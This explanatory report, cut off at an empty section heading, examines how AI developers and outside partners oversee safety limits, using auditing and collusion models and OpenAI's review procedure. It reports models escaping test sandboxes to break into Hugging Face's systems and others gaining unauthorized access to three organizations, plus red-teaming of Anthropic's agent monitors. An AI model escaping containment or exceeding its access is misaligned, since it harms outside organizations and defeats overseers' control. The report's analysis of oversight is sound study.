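# Internal and partner oversight of an AI developer's safety limits

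## What is there to oversee, and who can do it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept limits on what they may do with those models. An agreed safety limit is a stated condition on training, testing, using or releasing a model that the developer has accepted by its own policy, by contract, by public pledge or under law. Oversight means checking that the developer keeps to the limit and acting when it does not. The developer's own staff and board can do this alone or share it with a partner, an outside body that takes part by agreement with the developer.

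Such limits cover more than public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes controls for research, when the company contains models in sandboxes (closed test environments), and for internal deployment, when it tests and monitors the models it uses itself. Some of the most serious failures of 2026 came before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that models in its own cybersecurity tests had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

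### Where the limits come from

The most familiar limits are company policies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025. These documents set out how the companies keep catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. For instance, under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks.

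A partner can obtain a limit by contract or similar agreement. Before publicly releasing its Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology.

A public pledge relies on the developer to keep its word. In November 2026 Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the promise, notes that safety, security and alignment work are exempt.

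Law is the remaining source. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

In practice, these sources differ in who can change the limit. A developer can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes and can withdraw a pledge with some damage to its reputation, but changing an agreement requires the other party's consent, and changing a statute requires a legislature. The sources also overlap. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its existing practices align with California's act and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

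### The five powers

Overseeing a limit involves five powers: setting it, seeing the evidence, judging compliance, stopping the activity, and telling others. Different people can hold different powers.

A developer that sets its own safety limits can also change them. In February 2025, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. The next version of its framework replaced that scheme with two thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability as the ability to introduce unprecedented new ones. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before deployment.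 In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported another rewrite, prompted by Astra nearing the Critical threshold for cyber capability. An overseer who may only check compliance has no say in whether a rewrite tightens or loosens the limits.

Evidence is hard to see, even for insiders. Homewood and colleagues point out that the people who implement a framework know far more about it than everyone else, including senior management, the board and most employees. Published policies and organization charts show how a company means to govern itself, but to learn what it actually does, an overseer needs internal reports, interviews with staff and, for some questions, direct access to codebases and monitoring systems.

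Judging compliance means deciding whether the evidence meets the limit. Homewood and colleagues separate this from judging adequacy, which asks whether the limit and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risk. A developer can therefore comply fully with a weak rule. Judging compliance still takes a lot of discretion when the test is whether someone has "sufficiently minimized" a risk. A reviewer can apply that wording as it stands, turn it into a list of specific controls and check that each exists, or turn it into a set of processes and grade how mature each one is. A reviewer who applies the wording as it stands has the most discretion, as does a developer judging itself. A developer can still reach an unwelcome verdict about its own product. In September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that its model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which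 obliged the company to apply stronger safeguards. This one case doesn't show how often developers miss or avoid such verdicts.

Stop authority is the power to halt or delay training, internal use or release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board can delay a release until it is satisfied on safety. A reviewer's finding of noncompliance does not necessarily delay anything. Homewood and colleagues consider three responses to such a finding: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Even the most demanding package they suggest uses the second option.

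The power to report findings includes internal escalation, which takes a serious or unresolved finding to someone with more authority, such as a board, and publication, which makes it available to rivals, customers and the public. Developers often keep a redaction right, which lets them remove material from an evaluator's report before publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the detailed limits on disclosure that Apollo Research, an evaluator of AI models, accepted from OpenAI in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI declines to attest.

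### Three ways to arrange them

Under concentrated oversight, the developer's staff and board hold all five powers. Under split oversight, the developer and the partner hold different powers or tasks, so the check fails if either does not do its part. Under overlapping oversight, the developer and the partner each check the same limit independently.

The table shows one typical version of each arrangement for a developer whose policy forbids releasing a model with dangerous biological capability until its safeguards are good enough. The developer has a new model ready, and the partner, where there is one, is an outside evaluator.

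| Power | Concentrated | Split | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Seeing the evidence | Developer runs all the tests | Partner tests the model's biological capability; developer tests the safeguards | Each tests both capability and safeguards |
| Judging compliance | Developer | Each judges its own part; developer combines the results | Each reaches its own verdict on the whole limit |
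| Stopping the release | Developer's leadership or board | Developer's leadership or board | Developer's leadership or board |
| Telling others | Developer publishes its own account | Partner reports to the developer, which publishes | Each publishes its own findings |

Suppose the model can give dangerous help and the tests that would reveal this take two weeks. Under concentrated oversight, the developer's team has to run those tests and its leadership has to heed the results. Under split oversight, only the partner looks for the capability, so if it runs out of time and trims its tests, the developer has no results of its own to use instead. Under overlapping oversight, both look for the capability, and it goes unnoticed only if both miss it.

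That advantage depends on the partner gathering its own evidence. Two reviewers who read the same selection of documents will tend to miss the same things, particularly if one of them made the selection. After the Hugging Face break-in, the nonprofits METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate its models' behavior. They had to ask for a more comprehensive set of transcripts because what OpenAI first provided had limitations.

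The developer sets the limit and decides on release in every column, although an agreement could in principle give the partner a veto. Charnock and colleagues consider four options for an evaluator with a serious finding, none of which lets the evaluator halt anything itself. There could be no formal procedure, or the evaluator could escalate to a senior employee, to an independent oversight body such as the board, or to a government body.

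Real arrangements often mix the three kinds of oversight. In 2024, the American and British government institutes duplicated part of the evidence by running their own capability evaluations of OpenAI's o1 model, but OpenAI still decided whether to release the model. The three labels therefore describe how people oversee a particular limit, not types of company, and one developer may use all three at once.

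### What each kind of partner wants

A commercial partner buys from the developer, sells to it or builds on its models. Such a firm has an interest in safety, since it may put sensitive data through a model whose workings it can barely see, but it also has an interest in the product arriving on time. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would carry out an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators have access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to large companies. NPR found that the two firms' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest.

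Homewood and colleagues list accounting, consulting, security-audit and law firms among the candidates for paid reviews, alongside specialist AI evaluators. Accountants have long experience of checking companies against written standards, but fewer of them will know how to test an AI model. Paid evaluators usually charge more for longer reviews, which gives a developer a reason to keep the review narrow. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator hoping for another contract has a reason to soften its findings.

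Nonprofit evaluators mostly want access, because they cannot do their research without it. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, except that it uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. It has also disclosed that this benefit and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with the developers' employees. Refusing fees therefore removes only one source of dependence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators.

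A rival developer has the expertise and a strong motive to look closely. But it also has a conflict of interest, because it stands to gain from finding fault and learning trade secrets. Still, rivals need some assurance about each other's safety. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta define acceptable risk in relation to what competitors have already deployed, so a lapse at one company can loosen the limit at another. Credible evidence that competitors are keeping their limits could reduce the pressure to release untested models.

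Government institutes do not depend on a developer for income. They want to know early what models can do, for public safety and national security, though a government may also want its own AI industry to prosper. The institutes can still depend on the developer for access. Those that tested o1 did so under voluntary agreements, which give an institute no more power to demand a model than a nonprofit has.

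The categories overlap, partly because the field is so small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that it has a few dozen organizations worldwide. People who understand these systems well enough to assess them have often worked with those who build them. But demand is rising. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. By November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a different task. Goodfire's role is far from inspection, since its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish what it discovers.

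### Finding, reporting and preventing

An overseer can find a breach, report it, or prevent it, and success at one does not imply success at the others. For example, OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess Astra, but SecureBio received four. SecureBio knew this at once and later disclosed it under AEF-1, a standard adopted by several evaluators that puts the time often needed for an independent evaluation at 20 business days or more. But SecureBio did not prevent the shortfall. It cut the scope of its assessment, and OpenAI released the model. The case does not show whether a fifth day would have changed any result.

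METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 came closer to prevention. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. These were weaknesses in a safeguard rather than breaches of a limit, and Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious ones. Any prevention depended on Anthropic's willingness to act, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal process for escalating the matter if Anthropic had declined to fix the vulnerabilities.

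Prevention is also the hardest of the three to verify, because a breach that never happens leaves little for an outsider to examine. In late 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It still believes that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had also described one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

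## What does theory predict for one, divided and overlapping overseers?

A second overseer can catch breaches that the first misses. Suppose a developer's safety team catches 60% of breaches of a limit, and a partner checking the same limit catches 50%. If their misses are independent, both miss a breach 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, so together they catch 80%. In general, independent overseers who catch a breach with probabilities p and q catch it together with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The figures in this and the other worked examples are illustrative, not measurements of any developer.

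### How overlapping overseers lose their advantage

The formula assumes that the two overseers' misses are independent. This fails when they share a blind spot, a kind of breach that neither can see. For instance, the developer may not have logged the activity, or both overseers may depend on the same incomplete set of transcripts. If the evidence reaches neither overseer for 30% of breaches, and the pair catches 80% of the rest, it catches 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% overall. Adding more overseers with the same blind spot cannot raise the total above 70%.

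How much the partner adds depends on what the original rates measured. In that calculation, the team caught 60% of the breaches it had evidence of, or 42% of all breaches, and the partner raised the total by 14 percentage points. Suppose instead that the team catches 60% and the partner 50% of all breaches, visible and hidden. The team must then catch 86% of the visible breaches, which leaves the partner little to find. Together they catch 67%, so the partner adds 7 points, compared with 20 if the two were independent. A developer could therefore have two good overseers and gain little from the second. To gain more, it would have to give the partner different evidence or let the partner gather its own, as METR tried to do after the Hugging Face break-in.

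Shirking is the other way to lose the gain. Each overseer may put in less effort because someone else is also watching. If the team's rate falls from 60% to 35% and the partner's from 50% to 30%, the pair catches 1 − 0.65 × 0.7, or about 55%, which is less than the team alone would catch at full effort. With these starting rates, though, the pair still beats the team alone at full effort as long as each overseer keeps more than two thirds of its original rate.

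Overlap also produces more false alarms. If each overseer wrongly reports a breach in 10% of sound releases, at least one of them will do so in 19%. To avoid these, a developer might stop a release only when both overseers object. That rule cuts false alarms to 1%, but the developer then stops only 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of real breaches, half as many as the team alone would have stopped. So two overseers make a developer safer only if one objection is enough to trigger action, or at least a closer look.

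### Split oversight as a chain

Split oversight works only if several steps succeed in a row. Suppose the partner sees the evidence of a breach 90% of the time and hands it over in time and in usable form 70% of the time, and the developer acts on what it receives 90% of the time. The whole process then works 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 57% of the time, even though each step usually succeeds. A single team that saw and acted equally well, with no handover, would succeed 81% of the time.

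The weakest step deserves the most attention. Raising the handover rate to 90% would bring the chain to 73%, while making the partner's tests perfect would bring it only to 63%. Handovers are hard at AI developers because evaluators work to release deadlines and confidentiality terms restrict what they may pass on and to whom. The chain calculation fits this setting fairly well, but it assumes that each step's chance of success is the same for every finding. If developers are slowest to act on the most serious findings, because these cost the most to fix, the chain will be least reliable for those findings.

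### Why a weaker detector can deter more

Catching breaches is useful partly because it discourages them. In the simplest model, a developer obeys a limit when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. The expected penalty is the chance of detection, multiplied by the chance that someone acts on the finding and by the size of the penalty.

Suppose breaking a limit would gain a developer 30 units of profit and the penalty, if someone imposes it, is 100. One evaluator detects 80% of breaches but can only write to the developer's management, which acts on 20% of its findings. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16, so the developer does better to break the limit. Another evaluator detects only 50% of breaches but has the authority to stop the developer and uses it in 90% of the cases it finds. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45, so the developer does better to keep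 the limit. Even if the first evaluator detected every breach, the expected penalty would be 1 × 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is still less than the gain of 30.

Stopping a release beforehand also takes away the profit. The evaluator with stop authority would halt 45% of attempted breaches, which would cut the developer's expected gain from 30 to 16.5. However, the gain can change quickly. If a rival is about to launch and being first is suddenly worth 50, the expected gain after accounting for possible halts rises to 27.5, much closer to the expected penalty of 45. Without the possibility of a halt, the gain would be the full 50, and a penalty of 45 would no longer be enough.

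This model fits a developer that knowingly decides whether to break a promise to meet a launch date, but it fits accidents less well. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not require anyone at OpenAI to decide that it should happen. Penalties can still encourage a company to build better sandboxes, but only if its managers believe an escape is likely enough to justify the expense.

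The 90% is also a strong assumption. An evaluator with formal authority to order a stop may hesitate to use it against a company it depends on for access, and an employee may hesitate to hold up colleagues' work.

### Overseers who can be bought

Economists have studied this hesitation as collusion, in which the overseer and the overseen agree to hide something. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models a company whose manager knows things about the business that its shareholders don't. The shareholders use auditors' reports to decide how to reward or punish the manager. The audits are imperfect, and the manager can bribe an auditor to change a report.

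In this model, auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager faces a large penalty. But the larger the penalty, the larger the bribe the manager will offer to avoid it, so the shareholders have to spend more to keep the auditor honest. Kofman and Lawarrée therefore find that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when punishments can be unlimited and auditing is free.

*A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) shows, in a related model, how much shareholders must pay an auditor to report truthfully. The manager will secretly pay the auditor up to the amount that a truthful report would cost him. Secret payments are hard to arrange, so part of the money is wasted and the auditor receives only a fraction k of its value. For a truthful report, the shareholders must offer at least as much as the auditor would receive from the manager. If the manager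 stands to lose 40 and k is one half, the reward must be at least 20. If he stands to lose 100, it must be at least 50.

Cash bribes are unlikely at an AI developer. A safety employee is more likely to want a promotion, valuable shares or the goodwill of colleagues, and an outside evaluator to want the next contract or early access to the next model. Because nobody has to hide these rewards, very little of their value is lost in the transfer. So k may be close to 1, and keeping the overseer honest would take a correspondingly larger reward. Nobody has to make an explicit deal either, as long as the overseer can guess what they would lose by writing a harsh report.

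Kofman and Lawarrée also model internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. In their model, the shareholders' best contract may use the internal auditor routinely and send in the external one at random to supplement the internal auditor's work. Will (1998), in *External vs Internal Monitors*, reads the random audits as a way to check that the internal auditor is independent.

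Occasional visits by an external auditor can be enough to keep an internal auditor honest. In a simplified example, suppose the internal auditor would gain 20 by burying a finding and lose 100 if it were exposed. If the external auditor uncovers half of all buried findings on each visit, visiting 40% of the time makes the expected loss, 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20, equal to the gain. With more frequent visits, the internal auditor does better by reporting the finding.

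At AI developers, the two kinds of overseer differ in knowledge as well as in cost and loyalty. Suzuki describes a similar trade-off at Japanese companies, where the auditor often has access to much inside information but may struggle to stay independent of management. Suppose a developer's internal team discovers 80% of breaches but reports only 60% of those, while an outside evaluator discovers 50% and reports them all. The internal team then reports 48% of all breaches and the evaluator 50%, so neither is clearly better. If they work independently, together they report 74%. This is a stronger argument for overlap than the one from detection alone, because the evaluator can also report breaches that the internal team discovers but keeps quiet about.

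Several of the assumptions fit AI poorly. Random audits require an auditor who can arrive unannounced, but AI evaluators usually come by appointment, often shortly before a release, so someone planning to hide a problem would know when to do it. An evaluator with standing access to internal systems could come closer to random auditing by choosing which records to open and when.

The assumption that an external auditor is loyal is another idealization. In the working paper that preceded their article, Kofman and Lawarrée considered a self-interested external auditor and found that the best contract stayed the same. Oversight can therefore still work with a self-interested auditor if the contract takes account of that self-interest. But Mookherjee and colleagues (2020) point out that experts often have earlier connections with the people they assess, as with credit rating agencies and borrowers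 or company directors and chief executives. Some of METR's staff have such ties to developers' employees. A contract designed for an auditor without these ties may not work as well when they exist.

Preventing all collusion may not be worth the cost anyway. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée suppose that some auditors are honest but the shareholders cannot tell which. To prevent collusion, the shareholders have to reward every auditor for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused for nothing. If they don't pay these rewards, the dishonest auditors can be bribed, which weakens deterrence. An AI developer that hires an evaluator with a strong reputation faces a milder version of this choice, because the reputation is some evidence of honesty.

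### When insiders have reason to look

An insider might also do a poor job for reasons other than collusion. In Will's model, an employer must decide whether to restructure a company. Restructuring helps if the company is in a bad state and hurts if it is in a good one, and finding out which takes effort. Unlike an outside consultant, an employee who investigates has to live with the consequences. In the basic version of the model, the employer should choose the employee if and only if their interests match.

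Will concludes that insiders are better suited to finding problems that come from outside the company, and outsiders to finding problems within it. For example, everyone at a company wants to know if its market collapses, but the staff would rather not find out that there are too many of them.

The same reasoning suggests how an AI developer might divide oversight between employees and outsiders. Its employees have good reason to look hard for hackers trying to steal a model. They have mixed feelings about finding that a model they spent a year building is too dangerous to release, especially if they own shares, so an outsider has more to contribute to that second task. Still, some employees join a developer because they worry about dangerous models, and their interests may match the purpose of a limit better than a consultant's do.

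Will's result depends on the kind of evidence available. If effort determines whether the monitor finds anything, the choice between an insider and an outsider also depends on what the employer does when the monitor finds nothing. An AI developer, for example, could release a model unless someone shows it to be dangerous, or hold it back unless someone shows it to be safe. Will also finds that an internal monitor is never worse than an external one when nobody can verify the monitor's reports. Outside evaluation therefore loses part of its advantage when its evidence is too confidential or ambiguous for anyone else to check.

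### Making two overseers watch each other

In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée consider the case where no supervisor is incorruptible. A principal, the person for whom the checking is done, sends two supervisors to examine the same agent at the same time. Both learn the truth and obtain proof of it, and the agent can bribe both to lie. If their reports differ, the principal rewards the supervisor who told the truth and punishes the one who lied.

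Suppose the agent would gain 60 from a successful lie and offers each supervisor a bribe of 30. The principal sets the punishment at 40 and the reward at 35. The table gives each supervisor's payoff, with A's first.

| | B tells the truth | B lies |
|---|---|---|
| **A tells the truth** | 0, 0 | 35, −10 |
| **A lies** | −10, 35 | 30, 30 |

A does better by telling the truth whether B is honest (0 rather than −10) or lies (35 rather than 30), and the same holds for B. The principal gets two honest reports and pays no reward, because the reports agree. The scheme works whenever the punishment is at least as large as the bribe and the reward is larger than the bribe.

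Sending two supervisors every time is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the principal could send the second only sometimes. If the principal always tells the supervisors whether they are first or second, or never tells them, collusion survives under reasonable limits on rewards and punishments. The principal can prevent it by only sometimes telling the second supervisor that they are second, and not letting the agent know when. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already lied can collect a reward for exposing the lie, and the agent, who has already paid one bribe, cannot profitably outbid that reward.

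Two conditions matter especially for AI. The supervisors must not communicate, and they should not expect to play the same game repeatedly, since repetition makes collusion more likely. Kofman and Lawarrée think it reasonable to rule out communication when the principal can draw on a very large pool of supervisors, as a government or large corporation can. The field of AI evaluation, however, is small, and evaluators know one another and return to the same developers with every new model.

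Overseers also can't be expected to have perfect evidence. Two honest evaluators can easily disagree about whether a safeguard "sufficiently minimizes" a risk. A scheme that punished the dissenter would punish honest judgment, and careful evaluators would learn to guess each other's answers. A developer could instead treat disagreement as a reason to investigate and punish only overseers who falsify or conceal evidence.

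### Dividing what overseers know

The chain calculation made split oversight look weak, but it left out capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the organization it oversees. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that dividing tasks and sources of information among several regulators can protect against capture. They assume that no regulator is selfless, and separation helps because it leaves each one less discretion to abuse.

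Part of the explanation is that pieces of information can be worth more to a corrupt overseer together than separately. Kofman and Lawarrée attribute this point to an earlier version of Laffont and Martimort's work. For example, a regulator who knows one damaging fact about a company might charge 10 to stay silent, and a regulator who knows two related facts might charge 30. If two regulators know one fact each, their silence is worth only 20 in total, so keeping them honest costs society less.

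Laffont and Martimort's result holds when regulators make "safe" corrupt offers, which the company would accept whatever its hidden characteristics. A regulator with only part of the information about the company has to keep such an offer low enough that even a company with the least to hide would accept it. Competition between the regulators then makes collusion cheaper to prevent. The result still holds if the timing or the company's preferences change, provided the offers remain safe.

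Whether to split oversight therefore depends on how likely capture is. The earlier chain worked 57% of the time, and the single overseer succeeded 81% of the time. If splitting prevented capture altogether, it would be the better choice once the single overseer was captured in more than 30% of cases. If each of the two separate overseers still had a 10% chance of capture, and capturing either one broke the chain, that threshold would rise to 43%. These thresholds will seem high to a developer that trusts its own safety team, but not to someone who thinks commercial pressure routinely silences such teams.

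Laffont and Martimort's regulators get their tasks from someone who wants to restrain them, whereas an AI developer usually divides the work among its partners itself. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements gave four organizations different tasks, which brings in specialist skills but lets each see only part of the company. Reducing an overseer's discretion is useful when the overseer might be corrupt, but it only leaves an honest overseer knowing less. Letting partners compare their findings would remedy this, but it would give up some of the protection that separation is meant to provide.

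### Redundancy and its limits

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (Landau, 1969) is the classic defense of overlap, which looks wasteful to anyone trying to save money. Landau begins with a flight that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. He writes that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system," which makes it both reliable and adaptable.

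Landau applies the same thinking to public agencies. In a passage that Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces, he argues that an organization with only the minimum number of parts could not detect error, because it would have nothing to compare its single source of information with. He also warns managers against settling on procedures too early, acting as if they know the answer when they don't. That warning applies well to AI, because developers are still working out which tests reveal dangerous behavior.

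The rudder story also shows that redundancy is most useful when the backup works differently from the original. An identical second rudder might have failed for the same reason as the first. The pilot did well because other parts of the plane could do some of the rudder's work by different means. By that logic, a developer that tests a model's answers would gain more from a partner that examines the model's internal workings than from one that repeats the same tests.

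But people, unlike aircraft parts, can put in less effort when they have a backup. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticizes earlier work for treating agencies' behavior as fixed, and builds a model in which agencies choose how hard to work and may disagree with the politician who appoints them. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, makes the best-known case that people's behavior can make redundancy dangerous. He was writing about American nuclear facilities, which had rushed to add guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

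Sagan describes three ways in which extra guards could backfire:

- **Common-mode error:** One fault brings down every component. An additional aircraft engine makes it less likely that all the engines will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard might be a terrorist's accomplice.
- **Social shirking:** People do less because they expect others to act. Psychologists have documented this as the bystander effect. It gets worse when everyone takes their colleagues' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.
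- **Overcompensation:** People take more risks because they feel better protected.

All three have plausible counterparts at an AI developer. Each evaluator with access to internal systems is another person who could leak a model or lose a password. If 2% of people with such access would misuse it, a group of five has about a 10% chance of including at least one who would, and a group of 20 has about a 33% chance. Safety staff may assume that the outside evaluator will test whatever they skip, while the evaluator assumes that the staff have already tested it. Managers may also release models sooner because outsiders have looked at them. Raising detection from 60% to 80% halves the share of breaches that go unnoticed, but a developer that then attempted twice as many risky releases would have as many unnoticed breaches as before.

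Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data existed on the size of these effects and that Sagan's conclusions depended heavily on his assumptions. In Sagan's shirking model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the combined effectiveness under each assumption, if the guards otherwise act independently.

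| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 each time | Multiply by 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's numbers, a force of six guards is useless, but a second guard helps under every assumption in the table, including his. An AI developer deciding whether to add one partner to its own team is at the top of the table, where shirking would have to be considerably worse than Sagan supposed to cancel the benefit. His warning applies more to a developer with many evaluators whose duties aren't clearly divided.

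Bunn adds that people can also be braver and safer in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight. It would also have enough people for a two-person rule, so that nobody handled a critical task alone. Similarly, an employee may be more willing to press an unwelcome finding when an outside evaluator has found the same thing.

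Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Common-mode error made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted effort and aggravated the damage. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is internally consistent, but it cannot show how often these effects occur. Its results also depend on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays the same as their number rises, which makes infiltration easier. The practical lesson for a developer is to expand vetting and access controls along with the number of evaluators.

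Better numbers would have to come from tests. Bunn recommended studying the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already staged, to see how performance changed with the size of the force. A developer could similarly plant known faults and record which its own team found, which the partner found and which both missed. Repeating the exercise with each overseer working alone would reveal shirking, provided the overseers did not know they were being tested.

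### Who chooses the overseers

Most of these models include someone who wants the truth and has the power to obtain it. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, shareholders write the contracts. In the model with two supervisors, the principal sets the rewards and punishments. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the regulators work within a structure designed to benefit society.

An AI developer's safety limits mainly protect people outside the company, but the developer usually chooses the overseers, decides what they can see and negotiates what they may publish. Its shareholders are a poor match for the principal in the theoretical models, because they may profit from an early release while others bear much of the risk. A board committee with a duty to put safety first is a closer match, though it depends on employees for most of what it knows. A government is closer still when the law lets it demand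 evidence and impose penalties.

In the earlier example, one evaluator detects 80% of breaches but has no stop authority, while the other detects 50% and has it. A developer that selects its own partner and wants to keep the option of breaking its limit would hire the first evaluator and keep stop authority for itself. It could then truthfully advertise the more rigorous testing, even though the second evaluator would have restrained it more.

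## How well does oversight inside the developer work?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the company's own people decide whether to train or release a model. The companies differ in who advises these decision-makers and who can overrule them.

### OpenAI's route to a decision

In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Each review covers the model and the safeguards around it.

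OpenAI wants checks within the research stage too. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough under stated conditions. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal to work towards, and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

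For releases, the most detailed public procedure is the one in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still referred readers to it in May 2026. The procedure has six steps:

1. Staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or needs more testing.
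3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The Safety Advisory Group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can accept the remaining risk.
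6. The Safety and Security Committee of the board can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Under the company's framework, leadership appoints the group's members and chair, decides whether to reappoint members after their one-year terms, and can act without the group's participation. A member who opposes a release therefore has to persuade the people who decide whether that member stays. Similar dependence can make collusion possible without a bribe.

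OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more separate from the chief executive than it used to be. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025) reports that when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senior employees. By September 2024 Altman had left and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was to be its chair. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the business, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

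At least one committee member is openly critical. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm.

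The committee has real power, but the published procedure does not require its approval before a release. It has to notice a bad decision and intervene, usually with information from the people who made it. In 2024 OpenAI promised the full board periodic briefings on safety and security, but these help only if they include the bad news. Review below the board is also partly optional. In OpenAI's November 2026 description of the three stages, staff determinations only "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group.

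Even employees can find the system hard to follow. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it, because safety procedures were so siloed. This is one person's recollection from before the 2025 framework, which lets employees request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

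### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

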